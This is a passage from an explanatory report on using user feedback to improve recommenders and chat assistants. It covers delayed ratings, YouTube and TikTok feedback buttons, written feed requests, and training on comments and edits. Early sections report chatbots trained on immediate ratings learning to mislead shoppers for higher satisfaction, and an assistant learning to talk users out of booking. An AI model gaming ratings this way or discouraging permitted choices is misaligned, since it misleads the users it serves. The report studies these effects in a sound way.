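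The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, not on what the chatbot said about them. A false claim can raise the shopper's hopes, but it can't make the television meet the requirement, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation has errors, as long as the chatbot's claims can't affect them. Such errors could still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong products.

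To measure how well shoppers really did, the researchers gave each shopper a score of −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. If the shopper bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8.

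Training one small model on immediate ratings raised its ratings but lowered this score to below zero. Training it on ratings given after the outcome raised both. When the researchers trained chatbots for restaurant recommendations and online course advising on immediate ratings, satisfaction again rose and usefulness fell.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The regret rate is based on how many buyers wanted to return it.

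| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company comparing them on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Their later ratings differed by more than a point. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were also not significantly correlated with how well its users had done.

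Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, where a higher score is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained on later ratings 0.50. The differences on a sycophancy test were smaller but in the same direction.

The shop was an easy case because the simulation had a complete list of product features and the outcome was clear at once. No such list exists when someone asks whether to leave a job or confront a friend, and a language model's prediction about the next year may be little better than the user's. A company could ask the user again later, but it would get fewer answers, and the user might have trouble separating the effect of the advice from everything else that happened.

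People who don't act on advice may never learn whether it was right. In the study, participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product met their requirement, they would have had no reason to lower their rating. Training on later ratings could therefore reward an assistant for being too discouraging, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to talk users out of booking. To prevent this, the company would have to tell people who bought nothing whether a suitable product had been available before asking for their second rating.

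## Letting users steer recommendations with dislikes or written requests

Surveys and delayed ratings help a company improve its recommender for users in general, but someone who keeps getting videos on a subject they are tired of wants their own feed to change soon. Most recommenders have a button for this, and by late 2026 several also accepted requests in ordinary language.

### What a recommender can infer from a dislike

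Someone who often watches baking videos might dislike one about sourdough because they are tired of baking, find the presenter irritating, or have already seen the video. Depending on the reason, the right response could be to recommend less baking, stop recommending the creator, or just not show that video again. If the company applies the dislike too broadly, the user misses videos they would have enjoyed. On Threads, for example, pressing "Hide" on a post removes it and also helps limit similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*. A user who hides a post only because they have already read it may get fewer posts like it.

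A second dislike makes the reason easier to guess. Suppose the first one leaves a 30 per cent chance that the user is tired of baking, and a 70 per cent chance that they objected only to that video or its creator. They then dislike a baking video by someone else. If people who are tired of baking dislike the next baking video half the time, and other people do so 5 per cent of the time, the chance that this user is tired of baking rises to

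0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81 per cent.

Even when the reason is clear, a recommender such as YouTube's weighs a dislike against other signals, including watch time. In a simple version, a video's score is the number of minutes the user will probably watch, minus a weight times the predicted chance of a dislike. This user watches baking videos for 1.6 minutes on average and gardening videos for 0.6. After the two dislikes, the predicted chance of another is 5 per cent for baking and 1 per cent for gardening. With a weight of 10, baking still scores higher, at 1.1 to 0.5, but with a weight of 30, gardening does, at 0.3 to 0.1. The company chooses the weight, and users can't see it.

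### Mozilla's experiment with real YouTube users

The Mozilla Foundation's *Does this button work?* (2022) tested four of YouTube's controls on people's own accounts. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension assigned each person at random to one of six groups, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Each of four groups had a button that triggered a different control: disliking the video, marking it "Not interested", removing it from the watch history, or telling YouTube not to recommend the channel. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button.

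Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with YouTube's later recommendations to the same person and counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the about 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model classified the rest.

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. According to Tubefilter (2022), the underlying rate of bad recommendations was 39 per cent with the button that did nothing, 35 per cent with "Dislike" or "Not interested", and 28 per cent with removal from history. These are shares of video pairs by Mozilla's definition, although Tubefilter describes them as shares of participants. The pairs had a high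 risk of being similar, so the share of bad recommendations in an ordinary feed would be lower.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the buttons had some effect, though a small one for most of them. The group whose button did nothing shows how often similar videos would have been recommended again anyway. But the volunteers had chosen to install a tool for studying YouTube's recommendations, so they may have differed from other users in what they watched and rejected.

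YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work, Deccan Herald reported. The first point has some merit, because someone who rejects one video about an election may still want election news. Mozilla itself says it is unclear whether a single button press should suppress a whole topic.

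The objection is much weaker for one of Mozilla's examples. A user removed a video from their history. Its title was about what eating cookie dough for lunch every week did to a grandmother's bones. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos with almost the same title, but about other people and other organs. YouTube could have stopped recommending these without hiding any viewpoint.

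### Simulated users who objected forty times

Liu, Wu and Resnick got a far more favourable result for one of the same buttons in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They ran 140 simulated users, programs that each controlled a YouTube account. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage, and the top ten beside a video, before and after each stage.

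After the first stage, the chosen topic made up 20 to 37 per cent of homepage recommendations. The table compares how well each control worked in the two studies.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla (%) | Average reduction on the homepage, Liu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43 | 49 |
| Removing videos from the watch history | 29 | 77 |
| "Dislike", on videos already watched | 12 | 45 |
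| "Dislike", on recommended videos | – | 30 |
| "Not interested" | 11 | 88 |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. Just refreshing the homepage made no significant difference. The study used only five accounts for each combination of topic and method, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. The researchers always collected these recommendations beside the same video from the unwanted topic, so YouTube may have been recommending videos related to that video.

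#### Why the two studies disagree

The simulated users were much more persistent than Mozilla's volunteers, who rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each among those who rejected any. The volunteers' videos could be on any subject, whereas a simulated user could press "Not interested" up to 40 times, always on the same topic. Repeated rejections of one topic are strong evidence of what the user objects to, as the second dislike was in the baking example.

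Repetition also helps explain the results for watch history. A simulated user that deleted the most recent video from its history 40 times removed nearly everything it had watched. When a volunteer pressed the button, it removed only the rejected video and left any similar ones in the history.

The two groups also behaved differently between button presses. Most of the simulated users stopped watching videos once they began rejecting them, so nothing they did contradicted their feedback. The volunteers kept using YouTube as usual, and Liu and colleagues point out that some may have watched videos like the ones they rejected, or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's.

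The studies also measured different outcomes. Mozilla recorded recommendations on the homepage and beside videos for up to seven months. Liu and colleagues' 88 per cent applies only to the homepage immediately after the last press, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. They ran their test in August 2022, two months after Mozilla's data ended, so changes to YouTube's software are a less likely explanation for the different results.

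"Don't recommend channel" performed about equally well in both studies. At the end, channels that the simulated accounts had rejected this way supplied at most 2 per cent of their homepage recommendations, and almost all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. Perhaps the button performed consistently because a company can follow an instruction about a channel exactly, whatever else the user watches, whereas it has to guess how broadly to apply "Not interested".

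Both results can therefore be right. Someone who repeatedly objects to one topic and watches none of it can probably clear most of it from their homepage, while someone who presses a button now and then will see little change. Mozilla's figures better reflect what most users will experience, since few people will press a button 40 times in a row.

#### Which controls people know about

Many people do not know about the most effective buttons. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of all American adults who use it. About 94 per cent knew of the dislike button, but 44 per cent did not know of "Not interested" and about 65 per cent did not know of "Don't recommend channel".

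People who had used the controls to remove unwanted recommendations rated "Don't recommend channel" 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness, "Not interested" 3.4 and "Dislike" 2.5. "Don't recommend channel" was also the most effective control in Mozilla's experiment with real users. Of the people who knew about the dislike button and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38 per cent had used it to remove them. Many dislikes are probably just opinions of a video, so a company that treats each one as a request for fewer similar videos will often be wrong.

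### What happened when TikTok accounts relapsed

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch, so it is a good place to compare the effects of a feedback button and viewing behaviour. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using simulated accounts on the mobile app, covering cooking, fitness and sports betting.

They first trained an account on a topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on the topic among the next 200 that TikTok recommended. Cooking grew to 44.5 per cent of the feed, compared with 8.5 per cent in untrained accounts. Sports betting grew to 44.5 per cent and fitness to 38 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent each in untrained accounts.

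The researchers then copied the trained account by recording the messages in which the app reported what the account had watched and resending them from new accounts. The copies received about as much content on the topic as the original, so any later differences between the copies came from how each was used and from chance.

In a preliminary test on cooking, copied accounts that kept watching the topic saw it in 30.5 per cent of their next videos, compared with 16 per cent for those that skipped every video within two seconds. For accounts that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75 per cent, which was not significantly different from the share in untrained accounts. Because these accounts had watched the videos they rejected, the button outweighed watch time in this test.

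The main experiment had five runs for each topic. In each run, some copies of an account skipped 200 videos and others used "Not Interested" on the topic for 200 videos. Half of each group then switched to watching every video on the topic for another 200 videos. The researchers counted a relapse when an account that had switched saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that had not.

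| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well as the button. Relapses occurred in 5 of 15 runs after "Not Interested", compared with 11 after skipping. The button may affect TikTok's recommendations for longer than skipping does. Another possible reason is that accounts that used the button usually had fewer videos on the topic left in their feeds, and so fewer chances to start watching them again.

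The experiment can't show whether a topic returns by itself, because the accounts that relapsed had both stopped objecting and started watching, and no account stopped objecting while continuing to skip. A recommender should respond when someone's interests change, and for cooking a relapse may be what the user wants. A relapse is more worrying for someone who marked betting videos "Not Interested" because they were trying to stop gambling, then watched a few in a weak moment. A company could keep such a request in force until the user withdraws it, whatever they watch in the meantime.

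Kaplan and colleagues warn that the button may work less well for real users, who are less persistent than the accounts in the study and have more than one interest. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

### Users who watch, skip and search on purpose

Some people try to train their feeds through what they watch instead of relying on buttons. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* interviewed 34 people, most of them aged 18 to 25, who mainly used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing pictures and videos. Of these, 21 had marked posts "Not interested". To influence their recommendations, 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, 19 had made searches, and 14 had clicked on posts to get more like them. Twelve had stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, in some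 cases hoping to change their recommendations.

Several users preferred swiping to pressing the "Not interested" button because swiping was quicker or milder. One worried that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach someone who needed it. This user treated the button as a vote on what other people would see, though its label describes only the user's own interest. Someone else might skip videos they normally enjoy because they want more variety, and a recommender that treated this as a loss of interest would be wrong.

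Searching didn't always work. One participant who had often searched for the anime *Haikyuu!!* kept getting posts about it even after moving on to another series and searching for that one. Another looked up exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made them anxious. Three people turned personalisation off, then turned it back on because the posts had become much less relevant.

These are people's own accounts of what they did, and the interviews didn't measure whether their feeds changed. The accounts still matter to anyone who trains on behaviour, because a company's records look the same whether someone clicks out of curiosity or to request more of a subject, and training on clicks mixes the two. If users had a clear place to make requests, they wouldn't have to communicate through their viewing habits. Becca Ricks, a co-author of Mozilla's report, similarly argued in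 Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* that platforms could ask people what they want instead of just watching what they do.

### How a written request changes a feed

A written request can specify much of what a dislike leaves unclear. For example, "Keep the baking, but not this presenter" shows that the user objects to the presenter rather than the topic. Such a request is also instructive feedback, because it describes what the recommender should have shown. The company still has to turn the request into a change in the ranking, which it can do with a filter, a profile, a re-ranking step or a combination of these.

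YouTube's help page gives this example of a request: "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes." A language model could turn part of it into a filter that keeps only guided meditations under ten minutes. Filters are predictable and easy to explain. They work well for exact limits such as length, but less well when software has to classify a video by subject.

Suppose a user asks for no politics, and 200 of the 1,000 videos available to them are political. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of the political videos and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, the filter removes 180 political videos and 40 that the user might have wanted. Of the 780 left, 20 are political. The user may also disagree with the classifier's labels, for instance on whether a video about how to register to vote is political.

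The company could instead add the request to a profile, a description of the user's interests that the recommender uses for every recommendation. A profile can last for months, and users can correct it if the company lets them see it. But it can omit the circumstances of the request. If the profile records "likes short guided meditations" and leaves out "after work", the recommender may suggest them at breakfast.

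In re-ranking, the ordinary recommender first picks a set of candidates, perhaps 200 videos. A second model then scores how well each one matches the request and combines this with the original prediction:

score = (1 − λ) × predicted engagement + λ × match.

Suppose a short meditation has a predicted engagement of 0.2 and a match of 0.9, while a football clip has 0.7 and 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the meditation ranks higher, with a score of 0.55 to the clip's 0.40. If λ is 0.2, the football clip ranks higher, at 0.58 to 0.34. Predicted engagement can therefore outweigh a written request, just as it can outweigh a dislike. Re-ranking also can't add items that the first step left out, so if none of the 200 candidates is a guided meditation, no value of λ will produce one.

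#### What the platforms offered in 2026

YouTube users can type a description of a feed they want, and the feed then appears as a separate option at the top of the homepage. In October 2026, YouTube raised the limit from one custom feed to three, or eight for Premium members (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feature was still available only in English in the United States, and a feed expires after 30 days without use (Engadget, *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*). Because the custom feed is separate, a request there doesn't directly remove anything from the main feed, but YouTube's help page says that videos watched in a custom feed join the user's watch history and may influence their main recommendations.

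On Threads, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Their feed then changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that posts shown because of a request would be labeled, and that engaging with many of them should teach the main algorithm to keep showing that kind of content (quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*).

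So a request for more of something can have a lasting effect if the user engages with what they asked for. But a user who asks not to see posts about a television show has few of them to skip or hide during the three days, so the recommender learns little that would keep those posts away afterwards. Making requests public also discourages the most sensitive ones. Someone who has had a miscarriage might badly want fewer posts about babies but not want to announce it.

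Instagram's controls start with a list of interests that the company's AI has inferred for the user. Users can remove topics or add their own, and a separate field lets them say what they want less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reports that Instagram extended the controls from short videos to its main feed in June 2026, but that users still could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow or for fewer adverts. The company decides which requests it will act on, even though an empty text box may seem to accept any.

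Facebook began inviting written prompts for its main feed and short videos in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 X gave paying iPhone users separate timelines on more than 75 ready-made topics, personalized by its Grok AI. X also introduced a way to "snooze" topics such as politics or sport in the main feed. Choosing from a list avoids the risk that the system will misinterpret a written request, but it is more limited because users can't ask for something as specific as baking videos without a particular presenter.

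#### Checking whether written requests work

No independent audit of these written controls seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether they work better than the buttons. YouTube says it is monitoring how custom feeds affect views, watch time and revenue, but none of these would show whether people got what they asked for.

A text in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, linked to a post by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argues that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want. A text box could restore that sense, and so be popular with users, without changing the feed much. A company should therefore measure what users see as well as ask whether they feel in control.

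Researchers could adapt the TikTok method by copying one account several times, then giving one copy a written request for less of a topic, using "Not interested" on another, and leaving a third alone. Suppose the topic makes up 30 per cent of the untouched copy's feed. If the request cuts this to 16 per cent, 200 videos from each account would be enough to show a significant difference. If it cuts the share only to 25 per cent, the researchers would need nearly 2,000 videos from each group, preferably spread over many accounts, to detect the change reliably.

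The test should continue after the request expires, with some copies skipping the topic and others watching it, to show whether the topic returns by itself or because the user watched it. The test should also count what else disappears. A request for less politics could remove every video about voting, which may include information the user needed.

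## Training language models on comments and corrections

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a pasta recipe and gets one with parmesan. They can press thumbs-down or type "make it vegan". Typing takes longer, but the assistant can act on the comment at once, so people write corrections for their own benefit.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5 per cent of the messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83 per cent. Only 1.25 per cent of all messages expressed praise.

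### Four uses for one correction

The simplest way to use a correction requires no training. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says "make it vegan", the model reads the whole conversation and writes a new recipe, perhaps with toasted breadcrumbs in place of parmesan. The correction works only while it remains in the model's input. If the same user asks for pasta in a new conversation, the recipe will probably include parmesan again.

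To make the change last, engineers can train the model on the revised answer. They can give it the original request without the comment and train it to imitate the vegan recipe. They can also train it with DPO, marking the vegan recipe as preferred to the parmesan recipe. The feedback-conditional policy, by contrast, keeps the comment in the input.

A third route skips the rewriting and teaches the model to act without the comment as it would have acted with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* calls this self-distillation. The model goes through the original recipe twice, once with only the request in its input and once with the user's later comment as well. For each token it calculates

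Aᵢ = ln[π(oᵢ | x, c, o₍<ᵢ₎) / π(oᵢ | x, o₍<ᵢ₎)],

where x is the conversation up to the request, c the comment, oᵢ the token and o₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "parmesan" a probability of 0.4 without the comment and 0.01 with it. Then A is ln 0.025, or −3.69, and training makes "parmesan" much less likely. If "boil" has a probability of 0.9 either way, A is 0 and nothing changes. If "garlic" rises from 0.2 to 0.3, A is +0.41 and it becomes slightly more likely.

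These values replace (R − b) in the policy gradient, with one for each token instead of one for the whole answer. Self-distillation therefore mainly makes the cheese less likely and leaves the clear instructions alone. Messages that aren't feedback also have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 × 4 was, and the values for the email were close to zero throughout.

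In the fourth route, the user edits the text instead of commenting on it, for example by replacing "parmesan" with "nutritional yeast". In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit supplies three kinds of training data. The edited recipe is an example to imitate, the two versions form a pairwise comparison, and the amount of editing is a score that the model can learn to reduce.

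Users may stop editing once a text is good enough, so a model that imitates the edited text also learns the faults they left in. Comparing the edited text with the original assumes only that the edit improved it, but doesn't show by how much. Counting changed tokens treats replacing one dangerous ingredient as a smaller correction than rewriting a greeting.

### Personal wishes and faults that matter to everyone

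If a user asks for a recipe to be made vegan and the company trains its shared model on the revision, people who wanted cheese will start getting vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give almost the same example of feedback that may help with personalisation but doesn't belong in general training. A correction such as "You left out how long to boil it", on the other hand, would improve the recipe for anyone.

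Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, filtered a set of real comments and kept the 47.9 per cent it classified as improving the answer for another user with the same question. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions judged 86 per cent correct and 7 per cent wrong, and couldn't assess the rest.

The same comment can express one user's preference or point out a fault that would matter to any user. If the user had already asked for vegan pasta, "make it vegan" would mean that the assistant had ignored an instruction. The person or model sorting the comments therefore needs to see the whole conversation.

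A company can still use the personal comments if it stores them separately. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's past messages in up to five points about how that user likes to be answered, and included this summary in the model's input during training. A model trained this way can learn to leave out cheese for a user whose summary mentions a vegan diet, without leaving it out for everyone else.

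### How much a comment has to say

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers to measure how useful different comments are. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer: one with a cause and its effect reversed, one with a crucial detail missing, one with a wrong name or number, and one with a logical step inverted. In one example, a command that should delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. People checked 64 of the altered answers and found that 92 per cent were clearly wrong.

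The researchers then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the faulty answers, with or without a short comment in the style of a casual user. The comment could give the fix, name the problem, or just say that the answer was wrong. The table shows the percentage of planted faults the models repaired.

| What the model was told | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
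| Nothing | 49.2 | 86.3 |
| That a problem existed | 59.5 | 89.7 |
| What the problem was | 65.9 | 92.8 |
| How to fix it | 80.8 | 95.6 |

The three kinds of comment added about 10, 17 and 32 percentage points for the smaller model, and 3, 6 and 9 for the larger one. The larger model had less room to improve because it found most of the faults by itself. Relative to the faults each model had missed, the comments helped both about equally. Giving the fix eliminated roughly two-thirds of the remaining failures, while saying only "wrong" eliminated 20 to 25 per cent.

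The figures in the middle two rows are less certain because the researchers tested those comments on 400 of the 2,000 faulty answers, so the rows don't all cover the same cases. In a separate comparison, the larger model repaired 81.7 per cent of answers with no comment, 84.9 per cent when told that a problem existed and 90.9 per cent when told what it was. On those figures, naming the problem added 9 points instead of 6. For answers that reversed cause and effect, the repair rate fell from 84.8 to 79.6 per cent when the comment was just "wrong", though with about 100 answers this could be chance.

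Nearly all the answers in this experiment were wrong, so a comment that an answer was wrong was almost always true. The results don't show what happens when a user rejects a correct answer.

The researchers also tried 1,000 real comments. The share of complaints that the revisions resolved rose from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller model and from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger. This evidence is weaker because the automatic check that decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults).

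### Whether the comments or the judges are at fault

An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found comments much less useful. It collected answers that users had complained about in real conversations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one from the original request alone. Even when a reward model was given the complaint, it scored the replacement that used it higher only 48 per cent of the time. Without the complaint, the figure was 19 per cent, which is less surprising, since a reward model that isn't told the user is vegan has no basis for scoring a recipe without cheese higher.

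Liu and colleagues also trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the replacements. They used complaints from two collections of conversations, which made four combinations of model and data. Using the content of the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, in three combinations and made no difference in the fourth. It lowered scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

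One explanation they suggest is that WildBench users already say what they want in their requests. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, and may follow explicit instructions less closely. Guessing would be reasonable when a user asks only for a pasta recipe, but not when they list every ingredient.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that automatic judges often miss the repaired answer. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, to choose between revisions made with and without a comment, without telling it about the planted fault. In 205 cases, the larger model had repaired the fault only when it had the comment, and the judge chose the repaired answer in 55 per cent of them. For the smaller model, it chose the repaired answer in 81 per cent of 574 such cases. With real comments, the figures were 34 per cent for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller.

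The judge probably did worse on the larger model's revisions because the two models had similar abilities, so a fault that one couldn't find alone was also hard for the other to find. Revisions made without a comment also tended to improve style more than content, and a judge that misses the fault may reward the better style.

This could well explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model didn't score the replacements that used complaints any higher. The same bias may also help explain why training on those replacements lowered the WildBench scores, since a language model judged those answers too, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models to test this. Until someone repeats the training with a better test, a team should check whether each revision fixed the fault the user named, not only which answer a judge prefers overall.

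### When a bare "no" is enough

A second attempt may succeed by luck, so an improvement after feedback doesn't prove that the feedback helped. To allow for this, *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares five fresh attempts with five successive attempts in which the model sees its earlier attempts and some feedback on each failure. The table shows the percentage of 40 programming tasks from the HumanEval Pro benchmark that each model solved within five attempts.

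| Model | Five fresh attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

The pass-or-fail verdict alone raised Sonnet's score by 26 points here and by 17 on a second set of programming tasks. It changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points on either set. Sonnet could apparently work out why its program had failed once it was told of the failure. Seeing the failed tests helped every model much more, partly because the tests revealed some of what the program had to do to pass.

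Bare verdicts suit programming because a model can trace what its code does. Yen and colleagues also used domain reasoning tasks, where an answer must meet a list of specialised requirements. In one, a strength coach for women has to refuse a request from a man and give his gender as the reason. Across six models, a bare verdict raised the success rate on these tasks by only about 1 point on average.

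The researchers also measured the share of requirements failed by a first attempt that the best later attempt met. With bare verdicts it was 34.4 per cent, no better than the 36.5 per cent for fresh attempts. Written critiques from a model that hadn't seen the grading rubric did no better either, at 36.8 per cent. When the critic had the rubric, the figure was 73.8 per cent. So the critiques helped only when the critic knew the standard the answer had to meet.

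When a request depends on personal taste, the user knows the standard. Suppose an assistant hears only "no" about its parmesan recipe and can think of ten equally likely complaints, such as the cost, the cooking time or the cheese. If it addresses one complaint in each new attempt, it will need 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one, and few users would wait that long. If the user says "make it vegan" instead, the assistant can address the complaint in its next attempt.

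A bare "no" is enough feedback when the "no" is reliable, the model gets another attempt, and the model can work out what is wrong from the request and its own answer. A capable model can often work this out when its program fails, but a weaker model may not be able to, and no model can if only the user knows the missing requirement.

Even a detailed comment doesn't guarantee a good revision. In the programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48 per cent of its revisions. Yen and colleagues had another language model classify 842 revisions from several kinds of task. It classed 22 per cent as addressing none of the feedback, 34 per cent as addressing some and 44 per cent as addressing all.

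Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke something that had been right. In a review of a podcast script, GPT-5.2 went from four failed requirements to one over five attempts, but it had met the one it still failed in the previous two attempts. An assistant could make the same mistake with a pasta dish by replacing the parmesan with a cashew sauce after the user had mentioned a nut allergy. A team that trains on revised answers should check them against the whole conversation as well as the latest comment.

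### What models have learned from comments

Jin and colleagues used comments from WildChat to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They had the model revise its own answers in response to the comments, then trained it on each revision paired with the first answer. In a control version, the model wrote new answers without seeing the comments or its first answers. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking into account what each user seemed to like. The last column shows length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of requests.

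| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| New answers written without the comments | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Answers revised using the comments | 52.0 | 35.2 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the comments, which added almost 6 points in the comparison that considered individual users and half a point on the standard requests. This difference makes sense if many comments express personal wishes, which help the model answer the person who wrote them but help much less with other people's questions. Including the summary of the user's preferences when the model answered raised the result from 52.0 to 54.9 per cent. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time.

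Comments can also help when they don't give the answer. In a separate experiment with 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, simulated users said only which step seemed wrong. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent across four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Jin and colleagues compared the trained model only with the model before this training, so some of the gain may have come from practising the problems again.

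In the self-distillation experiments, the researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and programming requests. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* suggests that smaller models interpret comments less reliably.

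The useful information in these conversations was in how people responded. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers instead worked much worse, cutting its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Older models had written many of those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new taste. Real people would be less consistent. A company would need to keep a separate set of adjustable values for each customer, or one person's preference for vegan recipes would change the answers everyone gets.

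### Learning preferences from edits

The system in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by keeping a written record of what each user seems to want. When a user makes substantial edits, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, such as "uses plant-based ingredients". For a new request, the system finds the most similar earlier requests, combines their descriptions and adds the combined description to the assistant's instructions. If the user then changes little or nothing, the system stores that description.

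They tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The best versions of the method reduced total editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

Two simpler versions inferred a single preference for all documents. They increased the editing of summaries by 20 and 35 per cent compared with using no preference, because a preference that fits one document may not fit another. For example, someone who removes parmesan from a recipe because a vegan friend is coming to dinner may still want it in other recipes.

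The evidence from real people is slight. Three people edited summaries to match a preference the researchers had given them. They left 60 per cent of the method's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent when the assistant had been given the preference from the start.

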